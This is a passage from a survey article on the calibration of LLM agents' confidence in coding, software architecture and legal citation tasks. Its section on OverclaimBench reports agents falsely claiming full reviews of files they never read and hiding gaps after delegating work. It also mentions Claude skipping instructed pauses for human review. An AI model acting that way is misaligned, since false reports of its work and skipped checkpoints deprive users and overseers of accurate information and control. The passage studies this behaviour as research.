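| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Forecasts made after the work were too high by 38 points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Most of the serious errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%.

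On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both overestimated the chance that a patch would succeed, whether it was their own or the other model's. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, at an average of 74% against 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% against 72%. Using a reviewer from another company therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence on much smaller jobs too. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it. They had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its forecast. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model overestimated its success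 rate, though most ranked the problems by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

### Forecasts before and after the work

In Kaddour and colleagues' data, forecasts made after seeing the finished patch tended to rank successes above failures less reliably than forecasts made from the task alone, even though the patch gives a reviewer more information. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). The intervals are wide, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. AUROC fell for all three models, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so this is weaker support than three independent experiments would give.

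A task from qutebrowser, an open-source web browser, shows how a patch might mislead its reviewer. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the component that displays web pages. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. Its main worry was that the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and it had no outside reference to check the name. Afterward, its estimate was 82%. The patch added the new option and a check for the right software version, and the reviewer thought that the "logic seems sound". The patch failed. The reviewer had become more confident even though reading the patch without an outside reference could not have confirmed the setting's name.

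Agents can assess finished work better when failures leave visible traces. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, where a failed run may show no sign of failure. A method that looked up similar past runs reached 0.86. The paper left out the benchmarks ALFWorld and WebShop because failure is already visible in the record of the run there, and every self-assessment method did about as well as it could. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.57 for stated confidence, close to what Kaddour and colleagues found.

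A good AUROC across coding tasks may only show that an agent recognises the easy ones, just as a good AUROC across mixed subjects may only show that it can tell the subjects apart. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates recognising easy tasks from recognising good work by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between two patches for the same bug.

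### Doubts during the work

If an agent's confidence dropped when a run was going wrong, an engineer could stop the run early. Kaddour and colleagues tested this using forecasts that agents made a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

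Most of this doubt did not help distinguish success from failure, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points against 38. Stopping the runs with the largest drops would have tended to stop the wrong ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

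Halfway through the work, Claude's forecasts were only 10 points too high on average and had an ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.37 after the work. But their AUROC was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The ECE was lower because Claude's falling confidence was close to its success rate at that point, not because the forecasts were better at identifying the runs that would succeed.

Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a forecast after every tool call, up to 70 calls. The Sonnet models became confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail, so their AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by chance of success as they progressed, but only GPT-4o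 became much less overconfident.

The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly conflict. The forecaster's role may also matter. In Barkan and colleagues' test, the agent doing the work made the forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent and told it to consider signs of confusion. We can't conclude much from a rise or fall in confidence until someone has compared it with outcomes for the same agent and prompt.

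Reasoning models were no better than others at these forecasts, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to be. Reasoning models had been far better calibrated in Michael and colleagues' age-at-death test, but there a model could judge the difficulty from the question. A coding agent has to notice a mistake in its own work, and extra reasoning may not help if it starts from the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

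### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues suspected that ordinary reviewers look for reasons to approve a patch, so they told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a probability.

A patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, shows the effect most clearly. The catalogue's search results needed to include an identifier from Project Runeberg, another book site, so the patch added one line that put the identifier in the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer noted that other identifiers were handled the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function builds the response from its own selection of fields, which didn't include the new one. The program would fetch the identifier and then drop it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and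 the patch failed.

Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52 because the agent took nearly twice as many steps.

The forecasts were much too high to begin with, so any instruction that lowered all of them would have improved the ECE, even if the reviewer didn't find real bugs more often. To check whether this had happened, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the prompt lowered confidence on good and bad patches separately.

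| Average drop in confidence | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the reviewer's confidence about equally on patches that passed and patches that failed. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on the patches that failed, as a better reviewer would, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). With only 22 Gemini successes and 27 Claude successes, the test could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate a small one.

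The bug-finding prompt also made the models agree less. Counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, all three models' ordinary forecasts before the work predicted the same result for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. So agreement from a second or third model is not much reassurance, even when the models come from competing companies.

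### A good score from a constant forecast

For GPT, simple arithmetic worked better than the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which converts a raw forecast *p* into a corrected one using two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to known outcomes:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a p + b)}}$$

The correction reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, but that result is less impressive than it looks, even on the original tasks. Such corrections also raise questions about how much labelled data they need and whether they carry over to new work.

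Forecasting GPT's 35% success rate for every patch would give an ECE of exactly zero without separating good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling can produce almost the same forecasts when the raw forecasts contain little information, because the fitted *a* will be close to zero and every corrected forecast will be close to the success rate. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this "bucket collapse" because all the forecasts end up in one bin.

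The Brier skill score exposes the problem by comparing a forecaster's Brier score with that of the constant forecast. If *r* is the success rate, the constant forecast scores *r*(1 − *r*), and

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{r(1-r)}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than repeating the success rate, and a negative value is worse.

| Brier score | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
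|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Bug-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Constant forecast at the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The bug-finding reviews had a skill of about −0.36 for GPT and −0.32 for Claude. A team that knew its agent's past success rate on similar tasks would therefore have made better forecasts by using that rate instead of the reviewer's probability. The review could still be worth running, because a specific bug report is useful even if the probability that comes with it is not.

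Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show the same thing with token probabilities. CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the problems in one test, but its average token probability was so high that using it as a forecast gave a Brier score of 0.856. Platt scaling reduced the score to 0.061. Always forecasting 6.5% would also have scored 0.061, and the skill of the corrected forecasts was about 0.001. The correction fixed the average forecast but added almost no information about which programs worked.

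Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open models, all small by current standards at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and did not run any of them as agents. They tried 17 signals computed while a model wrote a program or afterwards, including agreement between samples and a model's judgement of the program. The best signal in each test had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no signal was consistently the best.

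The models were also told to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know", with a heavy penalty for mistakes. This is close to the scoring rule Vempala proposes for benchmarks. In one example, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is a difference of two squares. Instead of abstaining, it wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares. Announcing a penalty in the prompt evidently isn't enough to make a small model abstain if it was never trained under one.

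### When failure costs money

Overconfidence matters more if an agent acts on it. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The models saw the results of earlier contracts before deciding whether to accept the next. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

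All the models kept giving average forecasts above 50% despite their recent failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose even though it had barely improved at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. It could already rank tasks to some extent at the start, and it began to use that ability when it declined the contracts it was less confident about.

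The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, though somewhat risk-averse. Even a well-reasoned decision to go ahead can be bad if the forecast behind it is wrong. Barkan and colleagues mostly drew the contracts from tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so the contracts included fewer borderline cases, which are the hardest to forecast, than real work does.

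### Code that works and code that is safe

Hidden tests usually check whether a program gives the right output, and a program can pass them while being easy to attack. For example, a login page may build its database query by pasting in whatever the user types. The page works for ordinary usernames, but an attacker can type a database command instead. An agent could be right to be 95% confident that the page works and still have no good reason to think it is safe.

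Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, measured models' confidence that their code works separately from their confidence that it is secure. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks, then ran one set of tests for correct behaviour and another that tried to exploit known weaknesses. The models were often overconfident about both, but they were worse calibrated about whether their code worked than about whether it was secure.

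The scoring probably exaggerated the error in the security forecasts. The prompt asked for the probability that the code was secure, assuming it worked, but a program counted as secure only if it worked and resisted the attacks. Suppose 60% of programs work and 90% of those are secure. The correct forecast is 90%, but only 54% of programs would count as secure, so a perfect forecaster would look overconfident by 36 points. Even with this bias against the security forecasts, the forecasts of whether code would work were worse calibrated, so that ranking is more believable than the size of the security error.

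Calibration was worse when the models worked in larger projects with many files, where they more often assigned high confidence to vulnerable code. Rejecting programs that failed the ordinary tests helped on the self-contained tasks. Asking the models to repair doubtful code worked less well. They rarely replaced an insecure component with a safe one, and their repairs often broke something that had worked.

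Models built only to spot vulnerabilities are also poor at estimating when their answers are right. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang trained seven models on C functions, about 54% of which were vulnerable. The models classified between 60% and 64% of the test functions correctly. Standard corrections often improved their calibration scores, but this didn't consistently help in deciding which classifications to accept and which to pass to a person.

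Engineers also need to know which parts of a patch to check. Gros and Devanbu took faulty programs written by GPT-4o and had stronger models find the smallest fix for each. They then trained a small model to estimate, from its own internal state as it read the code, which lines the fix would change. The squared error of its forecasts was about a fifth lower than that of a constant forecast (a Brier skill score of about 0.2). The gain was modest, but the method did not need access to the internals of the model that wrote the code.

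*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five token-based confidence scores for 14 models that fixed bugs, patched vulnerabilities or responded to review comments. The lowest token probability in the revision gave the best calibration after correction. An average can hide a doubtful token because most of a revision is routine. If 100 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that matters has 0.30, the average is still 0.98.

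### Reports of work that didn't happen

An agent may also misreport what it did, which is easier to check than whether its code is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing jobs such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers asked the agent in its prompt to describe the scope of its review, then compared that description with a log of its tool calls.

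A file counted as read if the agent saw one line that appeared in no other file, whether by opening the file or through a search. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

| | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
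|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

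Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Delegating helped them cover more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In a related benchmark, *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents, and both groups claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise.

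OverclaimBench doesn't measure calibration, because nobody asked the agents for a probability. But when an agent states flatly that it has reviewed every file, the reader has no reason to doubt it. Obscure subject matter can't explain a false claim of this kind, since the agent had access to the record of which files it had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

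The rates would probably be lower on ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined the jobs mainly against Claude Opus. A simple program can compare the files an agent was supposed to read with those it opened, which is a better check than asking the agent whether it was thorough.

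### Newer models and a familiar subject

Developers have since replaced all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Newer agents solve more tasks, which would reduce overconfidence if their forecasts stayed the same. In the most recent measurement, from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was still too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon.

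The prompt included a reminder that the hidden cases might differ from those the models had worked with, and a request to name the main risk. Both should have lowered the forecasts. The models forecast only 27% of the actual drop in score where the hidden cases differed by design, and 55% where the practice cases came with answers. Because these forecasts were of a score rather than outright success, the gaps can't be compared directly with those from February to see whether agents have improved.

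Familiarity with software in general therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. Knowing a programming language well helps an agent write a plausible patch, but whether the patch works also depends on details of the particular system. Task difficulty may explain part of the overconfidence, since Kaddour and colleagues' agents solved at most 35% of their tasks, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why their forecasts ranked good and bad patches so poorly. None of these experiments compared popular programming languages with obscure ones at the same level of difficulty, so agents could be even more overconfident with unfamiliar kinds of software. A team that uses agents for coding can run tests, record how often the patches pass and adjust its trust accordingly, which is much harder to do for a decision about architecture.

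## Software architecture, where decisions have no answer key

An architecture decision is a choice about a system's structure that is hard to reverse, such as where to store data or which parts of a program run separately. Some teams record these choices in architectural decision records, short documents that give the context, the decision and its expected consequences. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2025) reprints one from TTA Hub, a system whose data other systems needed to use. The team could have opened up the interface that its own website already used, but that would have made the interface harder to change quickly. It chose instead to build a second interface for outsiders and maintain both.

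If an agent had recommended this choice with 80% confidence, it would be hard to say whether the agent was right, because competent architects might have chosen either option. The main drawback, having to maintain two interfaces, builds up over years. The team also built only one option, so nobody can observe what the other would have led to. Even if the new interface works well, the old one might have worked equally well for less money.

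Nobody can calculate a calibration score without an agreed outcome, which may be one reason researchers have studied design so little. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) cites a review of research up to January 2024 in which 0.92% of the studies concerned software design, and suggests that design outcomes are harder to specify and evaluate than code.

Researchers who study architecture mostly compare a model's output with a reference answer. In *Software Architecture Meets LLMs*, Schmid, Hey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 papers published up to March 2025, 14 of which applied language models to architecture tasks. The measures they list include precision (the share of a model's answers that match the reference), recall (the share of the reference that the model found) and scores for how similar two texts are. None of these measures compares a model's confidence with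 its accuracy.

### Facts about a system

Some questions about architecture do have an answer key. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026) tested nine commercial models from mid-2025 on three robot systems. The systems used ROS2, a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over named channels. The researchers recorded each system's connections while it ran, then gave the models this record and asked factual questions, such as whether one node could send messages to another.

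The models answered 97.3% of 11,070 questions correctly. Of the 300 errors, 297 were about whether a communication path existed between two nodes. Nearly all of these involved a channel that every ROS2 node uses to announce changes to its settings. Duits and colleagues counted this channel as a path between nodes, while several models dismissed it as system-wide. The researchers acknowledge that some "wrong" answers may be valid under another interpretation, so even this answer key depended partly on how they defined a path.

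GPT-4.1 answered 92.8% of its 1,230 questions correctly, but just 18 of the 107 for which the settings channel was the only path. If it had reported 93% confidence in every answer, it would have looked calibrated overall but been overconfident by 76 percentage points on those 107.

The researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, as a sign of certainty and didn't ask the models for their confidence. But they calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a much older model, so it doesn't show how sure the answering models were. Perplexity was also a poor guide to accuracy. ChatGPT-4o's answers had the lowest perplexity, though it was one of the three least accurate models. The answers from o4-mini had the highest, and about 99% were correct.

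### Whether code follows a decision

Checking code against an earlier decision takes more judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) took 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects and extracted 1,317 decisions that they treated as accepted. A search tool found the five passages of code most similar to each decision. Marco-o1, a small reasoning model, then judged whether the code followed the decision, violated it, or was not enough to tell. Three other small models reviewed its answer.

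The researchers checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. The table gives the share of each kind of case that each model labelled correctly.

| Researchers' judgement | Marco-o1 | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code follows the decision | 100% | 96% | 98% | 79% |
| Code doesn't follow it | 88% | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Code can't settle the question | 69% | 64% | 67% | 92% |
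| All cases | 91% | 85% | 90% | 83% |

All four models did much better than the roughly 59% they would have scored by always answering that the code followed the decision. But three of them often failed to recognise when the code couldn't show whether a decision had been followed, as with decisions about costs or team procedures. Llama recognised most of these cases only because it so often answered that the code couldn't show this, and 42% of those answers were wrong.

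Marco-o1's precision and recall imply that it made 27 errors in the sample. In 20 of them, it would have falsely reassured an architect by reporting that the code followed the decision when the code either didn't follow it or didn't provide enough evidence to tell.

Su and colleagues also sorted the 92 cases in which models went wrong by the kind of decision involved:

| Kind of decision | Cases with errors |
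|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 |
| Broad principles or intentions | 24 |
| Interactions between modules or services | 16 |
| Complicated conditions | 9 |
| Dependence on context, such as behaviour visible only at runtime | 4 |

Many of these decisions depend on information outside any single passage of code. To judge a rule about how two services communicate, for example, a model may need to trace a request through both. The paper doesn't report how many of the 305 decisions were of each kind, so the counts can't be turned into error rates. Infrastructure may top the list partly because such decisions are common. The researchers gave the models only source-code files, so the models may never have seen the deployment settings they needed.

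The researchers measured agreement rather than confidence, and found that the four models agreed on 83% of judgements on average. But the three reviewing models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. Agreement could serve as a measure of confidence only if someone checked how often unanimous judgements turned out to be right.

### Reasons for a decision

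Architects also need to explain their decisions, and a list of good reasons can always be extended. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, along with the decisions people made and their reasons. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, each problem and decision and asked for the reasons. They tried a direct request, step-by-step instructions, and a team of five agents that could search the web.

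Depending on the method, the models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons. Only 24% to 28% of the models' reasons matched one from the experts, but the experts usually gave fewer than three reasons each, and the researchers judged most of the models' additional reasons correct and helpful. They classed only 2% to 3% of all reasons as misleading.

Zhou and colleagues did not record how confident the models were, but their results show how much a calibration score would depend on the answer key. Suppose the models had reported 90% confidence in every reason they gave in response to the direct request.

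| What counts as right | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reason matches one from the experts | 27% | +63 points |
| The reason matches, or the researchers judged it helpful | 92% | −2 points |

The same answers with the same confidence would look very overconfident against the first key and slightly underconfident against the second. The second key is more reasonable, since an expert's short forum post was not meant to be complete. But it relies on the researchers' opinion of what is helpful, and a sensible reason for a decision doesn't show that the decision worked.

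The task may also encourage one-sided answers, because the models had to justify a decision that someone had already made. Only 16% of the responses to the direct request discussed any weakness in the decision. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that running components as separate processes would use a system's resources more efficiently, but it left out the overhead of passing data between them. It included that overhead when step-by-step instructions asked for disadvantages as well as advantages. An agent that recommends a design and then estimates its chance of success could make the same mistake if it has considered only the design's advantages.

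### Whole designs

In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet design complete systems. They gave it a written guide to Attribute-Driven Design, a method in which an architect ranks the system's requirements, then works through them in rounds, choosing patterns and defining components. They also told Claude to pause after each step for human review, but it often did not. The researchers deliberately made few corrections.

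One of the systems sold event tickets. Two professional architects reviewed the design in a 90-minute meeting and rated whether it met each of eight requirements. Of their 16 ratings, five were "yes", nine were "partial" and two were "no". Both architects rejected the plan for recovering from a failure. Claude had put a recovery component inside individual services, while the architects thought recovery should be managed across the whole system.

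The researchers didn't ask Claude how likely its design was to meet each requirement. If they had, they would have needed to decide how to count "partial" ratings, since the design's success rate was 31% with those counted as failures and 88% with them counted as successes. The two architects gave the same rating on seven of the eight requirements, but they worked for the same company and were judging a document rather than a working system.

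Cervantes and colleagues also compared Claude's design for a hotel pricing system with a published design for the same system. The major choices were similar, such as dividing the system into small services, but the researchers note that these choices are very common today. An agent could match a published design by proposing whatever is most popular, without knowing whether it suits the case.

Resembling real decisions does not make a proposal better. Dhar and colleagues trained models on past decision records and gave them similar examples to work from. On a dataset of 4,344 records, this brought the models' output closer to what teams had written, according to automated measures, but people who compared the outputs did not consistently prefer any one approach.

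### Knowing the patterns and knowing the system

An agent can know a lot about software architecture in general but very little about the system it is working on. For example, it may have learned from textbooks that splitting a service can let two teams release their work separately, but not know that one company's nightly invoicing job reads data from both halves of the service, so a change to either half can break it. The agent may be right to be 95% confident in the general principle and still have little basis for applying it to that company.

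Practitioners seem to notice this difference. Wang and colleagues analysed 291 design conversations between developers and ChatGPT and surveyed 65 practitioners. Developers mostly used ChatGPT to acquire knowledge and write design-related code. The surveyed practitioners valued language models as an alternative to search engines but listed dependence on project context among the models' limitations. Duits and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Amalfitano and colleagues (2026), in which models had to work out a system's architecture from its code. The models were generally good at naming the broad architectural style but struggled with implementation details.

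Supplying the missing details may help, since the high scores on ROS2 systems suggest that models can use a complete description well, at least for simple factual questions. But a real company's documents are rarely complete, and a model may ignore information it has been given. For example, Claude's design for the ticketing system largely left out a connection to a separate venue management system, even though the requirements included it.

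Researchers could test whether an agent's confidence depends on knowledge of the particular system by asking for the same forecast with and without the files that describe how a company deploys its software. If the agent remained 90% confident without information that the forecast depended on, its confidence would reflect general knowledge of the architectural pattern rather than an assessment of that company's case.

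### Turning a proposal into forecasts

Nobody can score the claim "this is the right architecture", but a team can score predictions about what will happen if it adopts a proposal. Suppose an agent recommends splitting an online shop's ordering service in two. The team asks the agent for three forecasts and agrees in advance how to check them. A load test will show whether the new services meet a target for response time. A program that maps dependencies will show whether the services have a cyclic dependency, meaning that each needs the other to work. Release logs will show whether the teams responsible for the two services release independently within six months.

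| Forecast | Confidence | Did it come true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The services meet the response-time target | 0.90 | Yes | 0.0100 |
| No cyclic dependency appears | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| The teams release independently within six months | 0.70 | No | 0.4900 |

The Brier score is the average of the three squared errors:

$$\frac{0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.4900}{3} = 0.1675$$

Nearly all of the score comes from the third forecast. That doesn't mean the agent was overconfident, because forecasts made at 70% confidence should fail 30% of the time. If all three probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would still have been about 0.116.

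Judging an agent's calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated agent made 100 independent forecasts at 70% confidence, its success rate could easily fall anywhere from 61% to 79% by chance. Few teams record enough decisions for this. Su and colleagues cite a survey of GitHub projects by Buchgeher and colleagues (2023), in which about half of the repositories with decision records had only one to five records. Several teams could pool their forecasts, but pooling can hide miscalibration on particular kinds of system. The teams may also be using a different model by the time the slower forecasts resolve.

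The score also depends on which forecasts the team includes. If the agent added seven predictions at 99% confidence and all came true, its Brier score would fall from 0.1675 to about 0.05, even though it knew no more about the split. The people who will live with the decision should therefore choose the forecasts. They might care far more about independent releases than about response time, but the ordinary Brier score weights both equally.

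Most importantly, the forecasts don't cover whether another design would have been better. All three could come true and the split could still be a mistake, because the shop might have met the same response-time target with a single service and avoided six months of work. Building both designs would give a fairer comparison, but few companies would pay for that. A panel of architects could instead compare the two proposals on paper, and the agent could forecast which one they would prefer. This would test how well the agent predicts architects' opinions, which may be wrong.

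Seeing results only for the chosen design can also bias the calibration score. Suppose two designs each have a 70% chance of meeting a target, and the agent's forecast for each is independently 60% or 80%, with equal probability. Its forecasts are correct on average. But a team that always builds the design with the higher forecast will pick one with an 80% forecast three-quarters of the time, so the designs it builds will have an average forecast of 75%. The agent will appear 5 points overconfident because the team tends to pick designs the agent overrated.

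Despite these problems, scoring forecasts would help show whether models are well calibrated in software architecture. The four experiments, on robot systems, decision violations, design reasons and whole designs, don't show this because none compared a model's stated confidence with its results. Decision records already have a place for expected consequences, so a team could add a probability and a deadline to each one. Coding agents are overconfident on repository tasks, which is a reason to be wary of an agent that is 90% confident in a service split, but the error could be larger or smaller for architecture.

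## Well-known and little-known law compared

Many legal questions have known correct answers, unlike questions about software architecture. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same kinds of question about a well-known law and a little-known one, and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Two data-protection laws

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Both laws cover consent, disclosure, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties. The GDPR has 99 articles, which websites around the world discuss at length. The Saudi law dates from 2021 and has 43 articles, and people have probably written far less about it.

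Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law, every one in both Arabic and English.

| Type of question | Number per law | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | Which article of the GDPR covers the erasure of personal data? | Article 17 |
| Verification | 18 (half with a false premise) | Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern reporting a breach to the regulator? | No, it covers moving data to another service |
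| Trap | 18 | Which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach? | None, because the deadline is in separate regulations |

In July 2026, Alrajeh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. All three answered from memory. The prompt let them answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure, so they never had to guess.

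| | Direct questions right: GDPR | Saudi law | All questions right: GDPR | Saudi law | Fabricated citations: GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% | 0% | 42% |

On direct questions about the Saudi law, the models named a wrong article in 60% to 77% of their responses, even though they could have said they were unsure.

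The models also abstained correctly on 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones. Recognizing that an article doesn't exist requires knowledge of what the law contains. The models did worst on questions about deadlines that appear only in the Saudi implementing regulations, fabricating an article in six of nine responses. In two of four responses about Article 32 of the Saudi law, which the government has repealed, they described what it supposedly covers.

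Asking in English didn't clearly help. Nemotron and Gemini did slightly better in English and GPT-OSS slightly better in Arabic, but all these differences were within the margin of error. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English. Alrajeh's sample was small enough that the test could easily have missed a gap of seven points, but not the gap of 60 points or more between the two laws on direct questions.

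Because of limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, 55 of them from Gemini. Gemini's 40% on direct Saudi questions is probably based on about ten responses. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses shouldn't favour either law. Paid models, or newer ones, may know the Saudi law better.

### Wrong articles that look right

The models' wrong citations mostly used article numbers that exist in the Saudi law, which has 43 articles. A compliance officer would probably find these harder to notice than a citation of Article 57. Fifteen responses concerned traps about rights that have a well-known article in the GDPR but none in the Saudi law, such as the right to move one's data. None of these responses carried over the GDPR's article number.

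On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was to be off by one article. A random wrong guess would be that close about one time in seven. So the wrong citations partly followed the law's organisation, which made them harder to spot. The models also overused certain articles. They wrongly cited Article 13, on what organisations must tell people about their data, 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times.

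Alrajeh suggests that software look up every cited article in the official text before showing the citation to the user. Checking that the article exists would catch few of these errors, because nearly all the articles exist. The software would also have to compare what the article covers with the claim. Alrajeh's automatic scorer could catch the errors because it had the right answers, which a law firm's software wouldn't have.

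### Confidence in fabricated citations

The models expressed little doubt when they fabricated citations. Their stated confidence averaged 0.91 on those responses, compared with 0.95 on correct responses and 0.84 on all incorrect responses. These averages imply that confidence was roughly 0.7 on incorrect responses that weren't fabrications, such as answering "unsure" when the law did have an answer.

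A law firm that accepted only citations with a confidence of at least 0.8 would still have accepted 82 of the 90 fabrications in this test (91.1%). Raising the threshold would block more fabrications, but it would soon reject correct answers too, because their average confidence is only four points higher. Alrajeh concludes that no threshold separates the two without rejecting most correct answers.

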